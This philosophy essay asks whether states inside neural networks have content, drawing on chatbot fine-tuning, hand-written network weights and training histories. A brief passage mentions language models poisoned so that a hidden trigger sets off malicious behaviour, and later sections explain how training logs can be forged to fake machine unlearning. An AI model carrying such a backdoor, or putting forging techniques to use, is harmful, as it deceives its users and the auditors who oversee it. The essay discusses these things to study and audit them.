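G is wrong about the Wall only if it has the third content. If most text corrects the myth, G also misrepresents the word statistics, but that error would disappear if enough people posted the myth online. So anyone who thinks G gets the Wall wrong has to say G is about the Wall.

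It is less clear that the history of training supports them. A vervet's false alarms never saved a monkey from an eagle, so the alarm's past benefits suggest that it is about eagles. But the chatbot's false "yes" earned the same reward as a true answer. Raters approved of all the answers rewarded in fine-tuning, and most of those answers were also true. If G's content is the condition that explains past success, this history suggests that G is about what the raters believe. Shea's example of a child whose clapping has the function of making a parent smile supports the same conclusion. Williams's reason for denying that pre-training selects for truth seems to apply to fine-tuning too, because fine-tuning does nothing to discourage a false belief that all the raters share. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the general point that language models have access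 to the truth only through people, who can distort it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges in their example were meant to reward truth. But that intention doesn't ensure that they do. And if the function comes from what the judges intended, it looks like the function of something people designed, and Shea leaves such functions out of his explanation of original content.

A better reply is that raters usually approve of "Paris" because they believe that Paris is the capital of France, and they believe this because it is. So truth does help explain most rewards, through the raters' beliefs. As with the frog, proponents of the theories have to choose a link in this chain, and say whether the chatbot's state is about the approval, the belief or the fact.

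The choice may also depend on whether anyone asked about the Wall during fine-tuning. Suppose nobody did, and G comes from a general mechanism for answering factual questions, which fine-tuning strengthened because its answers to other questions were true and raters therefore liked them. On Millikan's theory, G could derive a function from that mechanism, as the baby's state for her father's face does. If the mechanism's function is to match the facts, G misrepresents the Wall. But its function might equally be to match what raters believe, since raters rewarded answers that fit their beliefs even when those beliefs were false. We need some other reason to choose the facts. One possible reason is that we want content to explain why people who follow a chatbot's directions usually arrive, and the raters' approval explains that only if their beliefs were true.

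The human-belief reading is also ambiguous. A state representing that raters believe the Wall is visible seems to be partly about the Wall. If it represents only that raters approve of "yes", it is about neither the Wall nor their belief. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system may not need states directed at the world to deal with it competently, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, someone could accept the paper's view of content without thinking chatbots any less capable.

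### Is the link to the world borrowed?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training a language model involves genuine selection but objects to what it selects for. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry. The frog has the states with content and also has to eat, and its success depends on its own contact with flies. In fine-tuning, the raters are the ones in contact with the world. They compare answers with what they believe and choose the one they prefer, and the network receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the network's only connection with the world is borrowed from the raters.

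This isn't decisive, because a borrowed connection doesn't imply derived content. No rater ever saw G, let alone decided what it meant. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that people help explain how a network's states come to have content, but deny that the content exists only in people's interpretations. A pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher's corrections also relies on the teacher's direct or indirect contact with the world, yet the pupil's resulting thoughts about uranium are the pupil's own. Cojocariu can answer that pupils have a connection with the world before teaching starts. On his view, a child has a wordless familiarity with cats before she learns the word "cat", and language only has to be coordinated with it, whereas the network starts with the words.

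He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's state is coupled to the fly, since it stops when the fly is taken away. Fires are among the distant causes of a chatbot's weights, but text about fires, rather than fire itself, switches its states on and off. As with the Othello network, this lack of coupling is a problem for Neander's account, but less of one for Millikan's and Papineau's, which start from what the consumer of the state needed to succeed.

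Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take a chatbot from Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong, the outside is a lethal near-vacuum, and there are dust storms instead of rain. The settlers soon use "heavy", "outside" and "weather" differently. The chatbot keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu compares the chatbot to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

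A historical externalist, though, would not deny the chatbot content just because it doesn't adapt. A frog that relied on inherited wiring might keep snapping at small dark things in a place where none of them was food. On Millikan's and Papineau's history-based theories, its state would still represent food or insects, but would now usually be wrong. Similarly, Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O when he first arrives on Twin Earth. The chatbot's advice on Mars may be bad because its states are still about Earth or because they misrepresent Mars, but they have content in either case. The example does show that the network needs new text to change, while the settlers only need to keep living on Mars.

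The charge of borrowing is weaker where human judgement plays a smaller part in the feedback. For example, developers also reward language models for writing programs that pass automatic tests. People usually choose the tests, but no rater decides whether a program passes. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. In their view, training selects some of these models' states because those states help the robot choose actions that change the world as required. If a language model is attached to a robot but gets no further training from the robot's successes and failures, its states keep whatever functions they had before.

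### When the two stages of training disagree

So far the raters have been treated as if they alone determined the answer about the Wall. In fact pre-training has an influence too, and the mathematics of fine-tuning shows how the two combine. In a common version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the engineers try to maximise

average reward − β × *D*

where *D* measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their values before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

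Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. Let *q* be the probability of "yes" before this training and *p* its probability afterwards, and let *r*(yes) and *r*(no) be the rewards for the two answers. With the usual choice of *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best value of *p* satisfies

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × *e*^((*r*(yes) − *r*(no))/β)

The new odds of "yes" are the old odds multiplied by a number that grows with the raters' preference for that answer. If most text corrects the myth, "yes" might start with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. With a reward of 1 for "yes", a reward of 0 for "no" and a β of 0.5, the multiplier is *e*², or about 7.4. This raises the odds to about 1.85 to 1 and the probability of "yes" to 0.65. Actual training only approximates this result. The old odds come mainly from what people write, and the multiplier comes mainly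 from what raters like. The formula has no term for the Wall, which can affect the answer only through writers and raters.

If the two stages favour different functions for the same state, we need a rule for deciding which function counts. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function depends on the effects for which selection has recently maintained it. His theory explains why an organ that helped an animal's distant ancestors, but has long been useless, no longer has its old function. Applied to a chatbot, the theory seems to favour fine-tuning, because that came last. G's function would then be to match what raters believe, or to match the facts if the raters' approval selected for that, even if G began by tracking word statistics.

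But this follows only for states that the rewards affected. Suppose another state helps answer questions about medieval bridges, but no question in fine-tuning concerned them. An organism's unused traits tend to decay as mutations accumulate, so when a trait lasts, something has often maintained it. A network's weights stay the same unless something changes them. So if function requires recent selection, the bridge state might lose its function just because nobody asked about bridges during fine-tuning. It would be more reasonable to determine a state's function by the last period in which training acted on it, which for the bridge state was pre-training.

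The penalty in the formula discourages any change to the model's answers that doesn't earn enough reward, so fine-tuning preserves some states because they reproduce the earlier model's predictions. For these states, recent selection supports the old function, or something close to it. A theory of recent selection therefore doesn't imply that fine-tuning overrides pre-training across the whole network.

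The two stages may also affect different parts of the network. Pre-training might produce a state that correctly tracks whether the Wall is visible, while fine-tuning changes only the later weights that turn this state into an answer. Williams describes something similar in a model that has only been pre-trained: if a text seems to be by someone who is bad at geography, the model might start from a state that matches the real capitals and then adjust its prediction away from the truth. In the Wall case, too, the state could be accurate while the answer was wrong. The answers alone wouldn't distinguish this from a network in which G itself was wrong, but interventions on the states might.

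Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a network's states don't match human concepts. A chatbot is trained first to predict what people write and then to give answers that human raters prefer, and no animal was ever selected for that. A state with this history might track some mixture of what is true, what people tend to say and what they like to hear, and we have no word for that mixture.

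### What the words in the answer refer to

"Yes, the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is a false sentence about the Great Wall, and we can apparently say so without deciding what G is about. Words have their own histories. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to whatever it was first given to. This is how someone can talk about Gödel even if all their beliefs about him are false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the text a language model learns from has a natural history of this kind, and that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer. Steffen Koch has also drawn on Kripke's account to defend the view that language models can refer. Grindrod thinks we should apply theories of linguistic meaning to the outputs, as well as theories of mental content, because the meaning of words depends on a language that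 already exists.

If they are right, a chatbot can produce a false sentence even if no state inside it misrepresents anything. This weakens the Great Wall example as evidence that G is about the world. The feeling that something has gone wrong may be a response to the sentence, which would be just as false if G were an accurate record of the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue instead that if states with content help to cause an output, the output gets its meaning from them. A photocopy can borrow its meaning from the author of the original, but chatbots produce sentences that nobody has written or thought before. A defender of inherited reference can reply that people also form new sentences out of old words, and that each word keeps its reference.

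Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. This requirement leaves room for an objection that Hattiangadi and Schoubye make in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*. They argue that almost any expression has several possible interpretations, and that a speaker needs intentions and other attitudes to select one. "The Wall", for example, could refer to the one in China or the one in Berlin. They conclude that language models lack these attitudes, so their outputs mean nothing, however readers interpret them.

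Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack these attitudes partly because the models learn only from text, which brings back the Vector Grounding Problem. If the argument from fine-tuning succeeds, learning from text doesn't by itself prevent a network from having states about the world. But having intentions takes much more than having such states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not attributing minds to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore grant that G is about the Wall and still deny that the chatbot's sentence is. Someone might object that the conversation settles which wall the sentence is about, since the user asked about China. That may well give the answer a meaning, but the user's intentions would then determine which wall it is about, so its content would be derived.

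## Networks whose weights were written or drawn by chance

The Othello network and the chatbot both got their weights from training, so the dispute was over what the training had selected. Other networks work without any training. They look like actual swamp people, and Papineau accepts that teleosemantics would be refuted if there were many of those. In most cases the likeness is superficial, because a person, a program or a language model set the weights for a task. Only a network whose weights came out right by luck closely resembles Swampman.

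### Writing a rule into weights

Anyone who knows a rule for a task can write it into a network directly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, describes an example for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced on top of it by moving left and right. The network receives four readings: the cart's position *x* and velocity *v*, the pole's angle *θ* and the speed *ω* at which the pole is turning. It computes

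*s* = 1.0*x* + 1.7*v* + 19*θ* + 3.5*ω*

and pushes the cart right if *s* is positive and left if it isn't. Suppose the cart is 0.2 metres left of centre, the pole leans 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right, and neither is moving. Then *s* = −0.2 + 0.95 = 0.75, and the cart moves right to get back under the pole. The network has 4,610 adjustable numbers, and all but six are zero. Four weights carry the readings into one unit, and two more carry the result to the output. It kept the pole up in all 100 test runs.

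Compilers can do the same for longer programs. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, mechanically translates programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues write in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that its purpose was to produce networks whose mechanisms were known, so that researchers could use them to test methods for working out what goes on inside trained networks.

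A language model worked out the six numbers for CartPole, though a person could have done so. Kundu was repeating work that Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT had published in a blog post on 2 November 2026. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of a game and a blank network, and asked for the weights. Astra had to answer in a single reply and could not run code, train the network or watch it play. On Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, Astra's network scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard method of training by trial and error. On two other games, Astra's networks beat networks trained for 100 million steps but not those trained for 500 million. Goworek and colleagues think the trained networks were probably a weak comparison, since another team reported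 a Breakout score of 679 for carefully tuned PPO, though perhaps under different conditions.

Astra might have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To check, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on these versions, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515. The ordinary network uses 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two units register the ball's direction, four others compute the column where it will land, and the next layer steers the paddle there. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. Two language models independently translated the weights back into short programs, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

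Kundu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and mostly different tasks, wrote down the grading rules before each experiment, and made several attempts at most tasks. For five control tasks, Claude had to fill in a blank network in one reply. Its median attempt beat a network trained with PPO for 100,000 steps on four of them, and its best attempt at least matched the longest-trained network on three. Claude also repaired trained networks that had got stuck. One of these controlled the car in MountainCar, which is too weak to climb a hill without first rocking back and forth. The car never reached the top in 1,024 runs before the repair, but always did after the best edit. After another repair, a moon lander that had only hovered landed in the right place 86 per cent of the time.

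All of these edited and one-reply control networks implemented controllers that were already known. The MountainCar edits used the standard rule of pushing in the direction the car is moving. For the lander, Claude rebuilt from memory a hand-written controller that comes with the simulator. Claude had no good rule to draw on for Acrobot, a jointed arm that has to swing itself upwards, and its networks did worse than even the briefly trained one. Astra had similar trouble in the tests by Goworek and colleagues when it wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task for which there is no simple program. Its networks were right about 50 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for a trained network.

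The most elaborate of Kundu's networks plays Go on a 9 × 9 board and has 1.48 million weights. Its inputs mark the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points, and its output is a score for each move. Claude could write code to construct the weights but could not run the network, simulate games or fit the weights to data. The network played 128 games against each of three trained networks and won 94, 88 and 85 per cent of them. A network with all its weights set to zero won about 2 per cent. The opponents were much weaker than those in the MIT study, and a simple hand-written program won 42 per cent of its games against the largest of them.

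Claude built the Go network from standard advice about the game. Connected stones of one colour form a chain, and a player captures a chain by filling the last empty point next to it. The network has units that activate when an enemy chain has only one such point left, and they raise the score of the capturing move. If any untrained network has states with content, the activations of these units are good candidates.

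### Clues to where weights came from

Kundu also gave Claude the weights of finished networks and asked what they had learned to do. Ten of them had only random starting weights, and Claude called all ten untrained, often because it recognised the exact range from which standard software draws starting weights.

Claude was much worse at saying what trained networks had been trained on. Kundu showed it the middle layers of three language models, one trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters. It answered "English" all 15 times, although it correctly found the component that copies earlier text in each run. Kundu also added dummy inputs and outputs to control tasks to hide their original size. Claude named a well-known task of the new size in 47 of 56 attempts. In the second version of this test, it was right in all seven responses that mentioned the dummies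 and wrong in all 21 that didn't. It did better with Atari games, naming three out of four, but for two of them it relied on remembering which memory address holds information such as the ball's position.

Written weights are also recognisable. In Astra's Breakout network, 4 per cent of the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 10, while in a trained network nearly all are nonzero, with a median of 0.08. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports that in 21 written transformers for language tasks, 99 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. An investigator can therefore often tell that a network is untrained or written, and work out what its parts do, while knowing little else about its past.

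### A writer with a past

Swampman's brain matches Davidson's by coincidence, but Astra's Breakout network predicts where the ball will land because Astra had the game's source code and was asked for a network that could play. Past events therefore explain the fit between network and game, but they aren't the kind of history that history-based theories require. The Go network had never played a game when Claude handed it over, so none of its units was there because of anything that unit had done.

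A teleosemanticist can look for selection further back. The rule that drives MountainCar is in textbooks because controllers that used it worked. Claude's network uses the rule because it is in textbooks, so the past success of other controllers helps explain why the network's units are there. This is plausible for MountainCar but less so for upside-down Breakout, where there was no earlier network to copy.

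The units might instead derive functions from the mechanism that made them, as the baby's memory of her father's face does on Millikan's theory. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) mentions an older method that fits this idea well, Schmidhuber's 1992 description of a network, itself trained by gradient descent, that outputs the weights of a second network. Astra fits less well. Goworek and colleagues suspect that its skill at writing weights came from reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewards programs that work. If so, training strengthened a mechanism for making things that do what someone has requested, and the Breakout units could derive their functions from it. But Shea's objection to Millikan applies here too, because a mechanism for making whatever works is too general to determine whether a unit is supposed to track where the ball will land or where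 the paddle should go.

In some of Kundu's other runs, Claude could test a network on a few batches of trials and revise it. Its first Acrobot networks pushed the wrong way and failed every trial. Claude reversed the sign, and the final networks beat the briefly trained network that had beaten its earlier attempts. The final networks have their sign because the opposite sign failed, which comes close to meeting the looser requirement on selection, with Claude's reasoning in place of a derivative. But if a better writer had got the sign right the first time, the looser requirement would give that writer's network a weaker claim to content than Claude's, and it is hard to see why the writer's skill should have that effect.

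Swampman could acquire a history by living for a while, so perhaps a written network could acquire one through further training. This is difficult in practice. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, a single standard PPO update removed most of a written network's success.

### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes a theory that avoids this search for a suitable past. Its central notion is a deployment function, which it defines at two levels:

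1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

If a component's deployment function is to carry information about something, it represents that thing, and it misrepresents that thing when it fails to carry the information. People use Astra's network to play Breakout, and four of its units help by predicting the column where the ball will land. These units therefore represent the landing column, even though training did not produce them.

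In 2024 Hurshman argued that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque neural network, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what those parts do. The abstract's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. According to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function, because this was how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

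The example shows that a part can serve a purpose nobody had in mind for it, but it doesn't clearly count against the history-based theories. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because structures made with it lasted, then the minerals also have an etiological function. The one-reply Go network is a better case because it had no earlier successes. It also doesn't depend on whether a language model has intentions, because even if Claude has none, Kundu wanted a network that could play Go, and the units help it do so.

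In one of the repaired MountainCar networks, which units have functions depends on whether training or deployment confers them. Kundu had trained the network with rewards for moving right, so it always pushed right and never got up the hill. Claude's best edit turned one unit into a detector of which way the car is moving, and gave it so much influence that the trained units now matter only when the car is almost still. If training confers functions, the trained units still have theirs, and the detector, which gets the car up the hill, has none from training. If deployment confers them, the detector has the important function, and most of the trained units do almost nothing.

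The theory also gives a simpler answer about the chatbot and the Great Wall. People deploy chatbots to answer factual questions, and the mechanism behind state G contributes to this by matching the facts. G therefore misrepresents the Wall, whatever the raters rewarded. But a pollster might use the same chatbot to find out what most people believe. G would be accurate for that purpose, and if both uses went on at once, it would have two contents. A defender could accept this and say that content is always relative to a use.

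The abstract's main argument against history is that the concerns of interpretability researchers, who study the insides of AI systems, are "largely ahistorical". They want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the system for, even if training stabilised that component for something else. The work on Astra's Breakout network fits this description. The language models that translated the network into a program didn't need information about who or what had chosen the weights, and they succeeded even when given no information about the game.

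Researchers also look for components that work against a system's intended use, and these are harder for the theory. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to identify language models that someone had poisoned so that a hidden trigger would set off malicious behaviour. A state that detects the trigger doesn't help the model's ordinary users, but an auditor would want to describe it as representing the trigger. Here the poisoner's intentions can supply a function. If unwanted behaviour arises in training without anyone planning it, there are no such intentions to supply one, but a history-based theory can appeal to what training reinforced.

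### Borrowed purposes and unused networks

Deployment functions depend on what people intend, so they can't explain how content first arose, just as the designed functions that Shea sets aside can't.

The content they produce need not be derived in the way a knotted handkerchief's meaning is. The person who ties the knot chooses its meaning, but nobody has to choose what a Breakout unit represents, and an investigator can discover that everyone was wrong about it. Still, the content would not exist unless someone had a purpose for the system. On the history-based theories, the purposes of teachers and trainers only help cause the history that fixes content, whereas on the deployment theory a purpose is part of what it is for a state to have content. On that theory, the content is therefore derived in the sense that matters for the Vector Grounding Problem. The abstract's project doesn't depend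 on denying this, because it is about which contents are useful for explaining AI systems.

Knowing a network's purpose doesn't always determine the content of its states either. The one-reply Go network recognises capturable chains from a fixed list of shapes with one to three stones. When a chain of four stones is open to capture, the relevant units stay off. This is an error if the units represent whether any nearby chain is open to capture, but not if they represent only whether a short one is. Both descriptions correctly explain how the units help to win games, so the problem of the frog and the fly arises again even for a network with a stated purpose and a known design.

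The theory also has trouble with a system that never works. In one of Kundu's Breakout runs, Claude's last permitted test revealed an error, which Claude corrected in a saved version it could not test. The correction stopped the network from serving the ball, and it scored no points in 100 games. Any unit that tracked the ball therefore contributed nothing to playing Breakout. Under the definition, taken literally, such a unit had no deployment function and so could not misrepresent anything. A defender might reply that the unit contributed in an earlier version, which would have scored about 32, but that appeals to the past. The defender might instead say that the unit would contribute if someone fixed the serve, but would then have to specify which repairs count.

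*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes written weights that steer a real tractor. Suppose everyone forgets about such a network, and it stays on a disk. It might keep its function, because the definition covers systems that people "design, deploy, or use", and it was designed to steer. But that is a fact about its past, and an accidental duplicate of the file would not have the function. In this case, then, the theory would be a form of historical externalism, with the designer's intentions in place of training.

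A defender could drop "design" and count only present use. The theory would then be ahistorical, but the network's states would have content only while someone had a use for them. If the forgotten network were still running on a tractor nobody had a use for, its states would represent nothing until a farmer found a use for it, and then they would represent the tractor's position again.

### Ten numbers drawn at random

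A very small network could work by accident. One with four inputs, two units and one output has ten weights (4 × 2 + 2). If each weight can have 16 values, there are 16¹⁰ settings, or about 1.1 trillion. If those values include zero and numbers in the right proportions for the CartPole rule, one unit can compute *s* and pass it to the output, while a zero weight disconnects the other unit. The four weights into the disconnected unit can then have any values, which gives 16⁴, or 65,536, settings that behave identically. Swapping the two units' roles doubles that number. A random draw therefore has a chance of at least 1 in 8.4 million of balancing the pole.

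Imagine that an engineer fills a controller's memory with random values, only to check that it can store them. The controller happens to be connected to a cart, and it balances the cart's pole. Nobody trained the network, chose its weights or intended it to balance anything. Still, less of this is due to chance than in Swampman's case, because people built the cart and connected the sensors so that the first input would carry the cart's position. The same ten weights would be useless if the wires were in a different order.

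According to the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Neander, the unit that computes *s* has no function and represents nothing, although its value matches the pole as well as it does in Claude's network. If the angle sensor sticks and the pole falls, the sensor has malfunctioned, because its designer gave it a function, but the unit has not misrepresented anything. Shea's verdict on a robot with no past suggests the same conclusion.

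The network has no deployment function either, until the engineer notices that the pole is balanced and decides to keep using the network to control it. The network then immediately acquires a deployment function, and with it content, even though its weights haven't changed.

Some of the ahistorical theories on which Swampman has thoughts from the start don't give this network any content. Nanay's theory defines functions by their contribution to fitness, and success semantics starts from desires, but the network has neither fitness nor desires. On Dennett's theory, we could predict the cart's movements by treating it as an agent that wants the pole to stay up, but there is little reason to do so because one line of arithmetic predicts every push exactly. A functional role theory does give the unit a content as soon as the controller is running, and it is the same content as in Claude's network.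 But the controller only takes in four readings and puts out one push, so it is hard to say whether that content is that the pole is falling to the right, that the cart should go right, or something in between.

The engineer could also draw random settings one at a time, try each on the cart and keep the first that balanced the pole. That network would be in the controller because of what it did, so it would meet the looser requirement on selection. The lucky first draw would not meet it, even if its ten numbers were exactly the same.

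## Identical weights with different training histories

A network that gets the right weights by luck has no training history. Two trained networks can have identical weights but different training histories, and a historical externalist may then have to say that their states are about different things.

### Yards and apples

The one-weight network, which could reach 3 from different starting points and on different tasks, is enough to test this verdict. Suppose that a cloth merchant and a fruit seller each train such a network, again with the squared error as the loss. The merchant's network is supposed to turn yards into feet. Its training example has an input of 2 and a target of 6, *w* starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.125. The fruit seller's network is supposed to turn a number of apples into a price in coins. Its example has an input of 1 and a target of 3, *w* starts at 5 and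 the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient is 2 × (answer − target) × input, so after one step the new weights are

yard network: 1 − 0.125 × 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = 1 + 2 = 3

apple network: 5 − 0.5 × 2 × (5 − 3) × 1 = 5 − 2 = 3

A computer can store all of these numbers without rounding, so the two results match to the last bit. Neither network now makes any error on its example, so further training on that example would leave the weight at 3.

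Both networks answer 12 when the input is 4. If training can confer functions, and if something this simple can have content at all, a historical externalist will say that the yard network's 12 represents 12 feet and the apple network's 12 represents 12 coins. Feedback brought one weight to 3 because there are three feet in a yard, and the other because an apple cost three coins. A theorist who looks only inside the networks has to give both outputs the same content, perhaps "three times the input". A theorist who also considers the networks' present surroundings can agree with the historical externalist, as long as each network stays in its own shop.

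If the files are swapped, the merchant still types in 4 and gets 12, the right number of feet. If content depends on the file's history, the 12 represents coins. The deployment theory implies that content depends on present use, so the 12 would represent feet as soon as the merchant starts using the file. The merchant reads it as feet in either case, but this reading gives it only derived content.

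Though it sounds silly, the historical verdict is much like the verdict that Oscar's word "water" still refers to H₂O on his first morning on Twin Earth. The reference of his word may change if he stays, so we can ask whether the swapped file's content could change if the merchant went on training it. The merchant's examples produce no error, so the gradient is zero and the weight never changes, but the examples would correct the weight if it were wrong. If function depends on recent maintenance, the answer depends on whether feedback that never needs to change anything counts as maintenance.

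Two networks can have different histories even when every number in their training is the same. Suppose a toymaker trains a third network to calculate how many wheels a batch of tricycles needs, and happens to use the merchant's starting weight, learning rate and example, with the 2 now standing for tricycles and the 6 for wheels. The two training logs are then identical, and the histories differ only in why the target was 6. A historical externalist who wants to say that one network represents wheels and the other feet must therefore count the tricycles and the cloth as part of the history, as well as the numbers that reached the network.

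### How likely a match is in a large network

A single weight can only go up or down, but a large network can diverge in far more ways, and small differences early in training have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both versions on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Changing one weight at the very start of training was enough to make the two runs reach different solutions.

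To test whether both networks had found the same solution, the researchers mixed the two finished sets of weights in various proportions. If they had, the mixtures should have worked about as well as the originals. Instead, the loss rose steeply between them. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so the runs might have found one solution with its units shuffled, but rearranging the units to match did not remove the rise. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5 per cent of the training. Pre-trained networks were more stable by orders of magnitude, although longer pre-training made some language models less stable. Even when a pair of runs is stable, the two networks end up in the same region of good weights but with different weights.

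The starting point also affects how models behave, so very similar training histories don't guarantee even the same behaviour. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and in how the same text was shuffled. Their final accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar, apart from two runs at the largest size in which the loss had suddenly jumped. Yet they often chose different answers, scoring only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

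According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, models that start from the same weights and train on the same data in the same order can still end up with different weights if they are trained on different types of graphics chip. The chips may add the same numbers in different orders, which produces different rounding errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) got exact matches when they recomputed training steps on the same kind of chip with a fixed order of operations. So one can duplicate a network by repeating its training, but only if the repetition is very faithful.

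Different training texts must sometimes produce the same weights, because there are far more possible texts than possible weight files. The largest model in *PolyPythias* has about 410 million weights. If each takes up 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power of 13 billion possible files. The training text is about 300 billion fragments long, so even with only two possible fragments, there would be 2 to the power of 300 billion possible texts. If the starting weights and the training procedure are fixed, each text produces one file, so a great many texts must share a file. Most of these texts would be gibberish, however, and the argument gives no way to find two sensible ones that produce the same weights.

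### Forging a history

Computer scientists have looked for such matches because of privacy law. In the European Union, people can ask a company to delete their data, and if the company has trained a model on that data, it may also have to remove the data's influence from the model, which is called machine unlearning. Retraining without the data is expensive, so some methods try to adjust the weights directly to values that training without the data could have produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that no one can tell from the weights whether unlearning has taken place, because two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights.

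They compare the model to a Lego castle built with borrowed bricks. When a friend asks for her brick back, the builder could leave the castle as it is and hand over an identical, unused brick lent by another friend. A less honest builder could paint some other brick to look like hers. The toymaker's two tricycles and six wheels are like the identical brick, since they would do exactly what the merchant's yards and feet did.

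Painting the brick corresponds to data forging. A training log records the weights at each step and the batch of examples that produced the next change. The forger leaves the weights in the log alone and replaces any batch that contains the unwanted example. If *g*(*w*, *B*) stands for the weights that result from training *w* on batch *B*, the replacement *B*′ has to satisfy

distance between *w*ₜ₊₁ and *g*(*w*ₜ, *B*′) ≤ ε

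where *w*ₜ and *w*ₜ₊₁ are the weights before and after the step, and ε is the largest discrepancy that an auditor will put down to rounding.

The merchant's one step is easy to forge. An example with input *x* and target *y* moves the weight from 1 to 3 whenever *x*(*y* − *x*) = 8. The real example, with input 2 and target 6, satisfies this equation, as do 1 and 9, 4 and 6, and 8 and 9. A forger could therefore claim that the merchant had trained the network on the price of flour, at six coins for four sacks. But suppose the log contains a second step, in which the real example left the weight at 3. The flour example would have moved it from 3 to −3. Once the weight is 3, an example leaves it unchanged only if the target is three times the input or the input is zero. A convincing forgery of the longer log therefore needs data that the finished network gets right.

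The pairs that would forge the first step lie on a curve, which has no area, so someone who picked *x* and *y* at random from a continuous range would have no real chance of hitting it. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove more general results in *The Measure of Deception*. For linear regression, which includes the one-weight network, the size of the set of examples that imitate an update to within ε shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For a much wider class of models, it shrinks at least as fast as ε to the power of (*d* − *r*)/2, where *d* is how many numbers make up an example and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. An image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so if *r* is small, a slightly stricter auditor leaves the forger far fewer options.

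If the merchant's network has a second adjustable number, *b*, which it adds to its answer, the forger can no longer find a different example that gives the same gradients. If *b* starts at 0, its gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. The gradient for *w* is −8 times the input, which makes −16. Anyone who knows both gradients can divide −16 by −8 to find that the input was 2, and can then work out that the target was 6. Suliman and colleagues prove a similar result: when a standard kind of image classifier trains on one example at a time, no two different examples give the same gradient.

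Different batches of several examples can produce the same weight update, because only the average gradient matters. Suliman and colleagues show that if a batch is large enough compared with the network's first layer, infinitely many other batches have exactly the same gradient. They constructed a batch whose gradient nearly matched that of 32 handwritten digits. But such a replacement may contain impossible pixel values, and they conjecture that finding one made of valid images may be computationally infeasible.

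Forgers can instead choose replacements from real data, but the resulting weights then match poorly. When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole batches, the weights were usually off by at least 10,000 times the largest discrepancy they saw between honest reruns, though the factor was about 100 with one low-precision number format. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable, and reports that the conditions held wherever the researchers checked. Suliman and colleagues think the proof covers only the existing methods of forgery.

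A forged log describes training that never happened, so it doesn't give a network a second history. To get two networks with the same weights and different pasts, someone would have to train a second network on the forged data. The yard and apple networks are a harder case, because they start from different weights and reach 3 by different routes. Suliman and colleagues say it is still an open question whether anyone can build a second route to a network's final weights from ordinary training steps. Historical externalists must accept a strange verdict about such pairs, but apparently nobody has produced a pair of any size.

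### Copies and partial copies

Networks with identical weights are common because people copy weight files. A popular chatbot runs on many machines at once, and starting a network on even one machine usually requires copying its weights from a disk into a chip's memory. If every copy counted as having no training history, history-based theories would imply that hardly any network in use has states with content.

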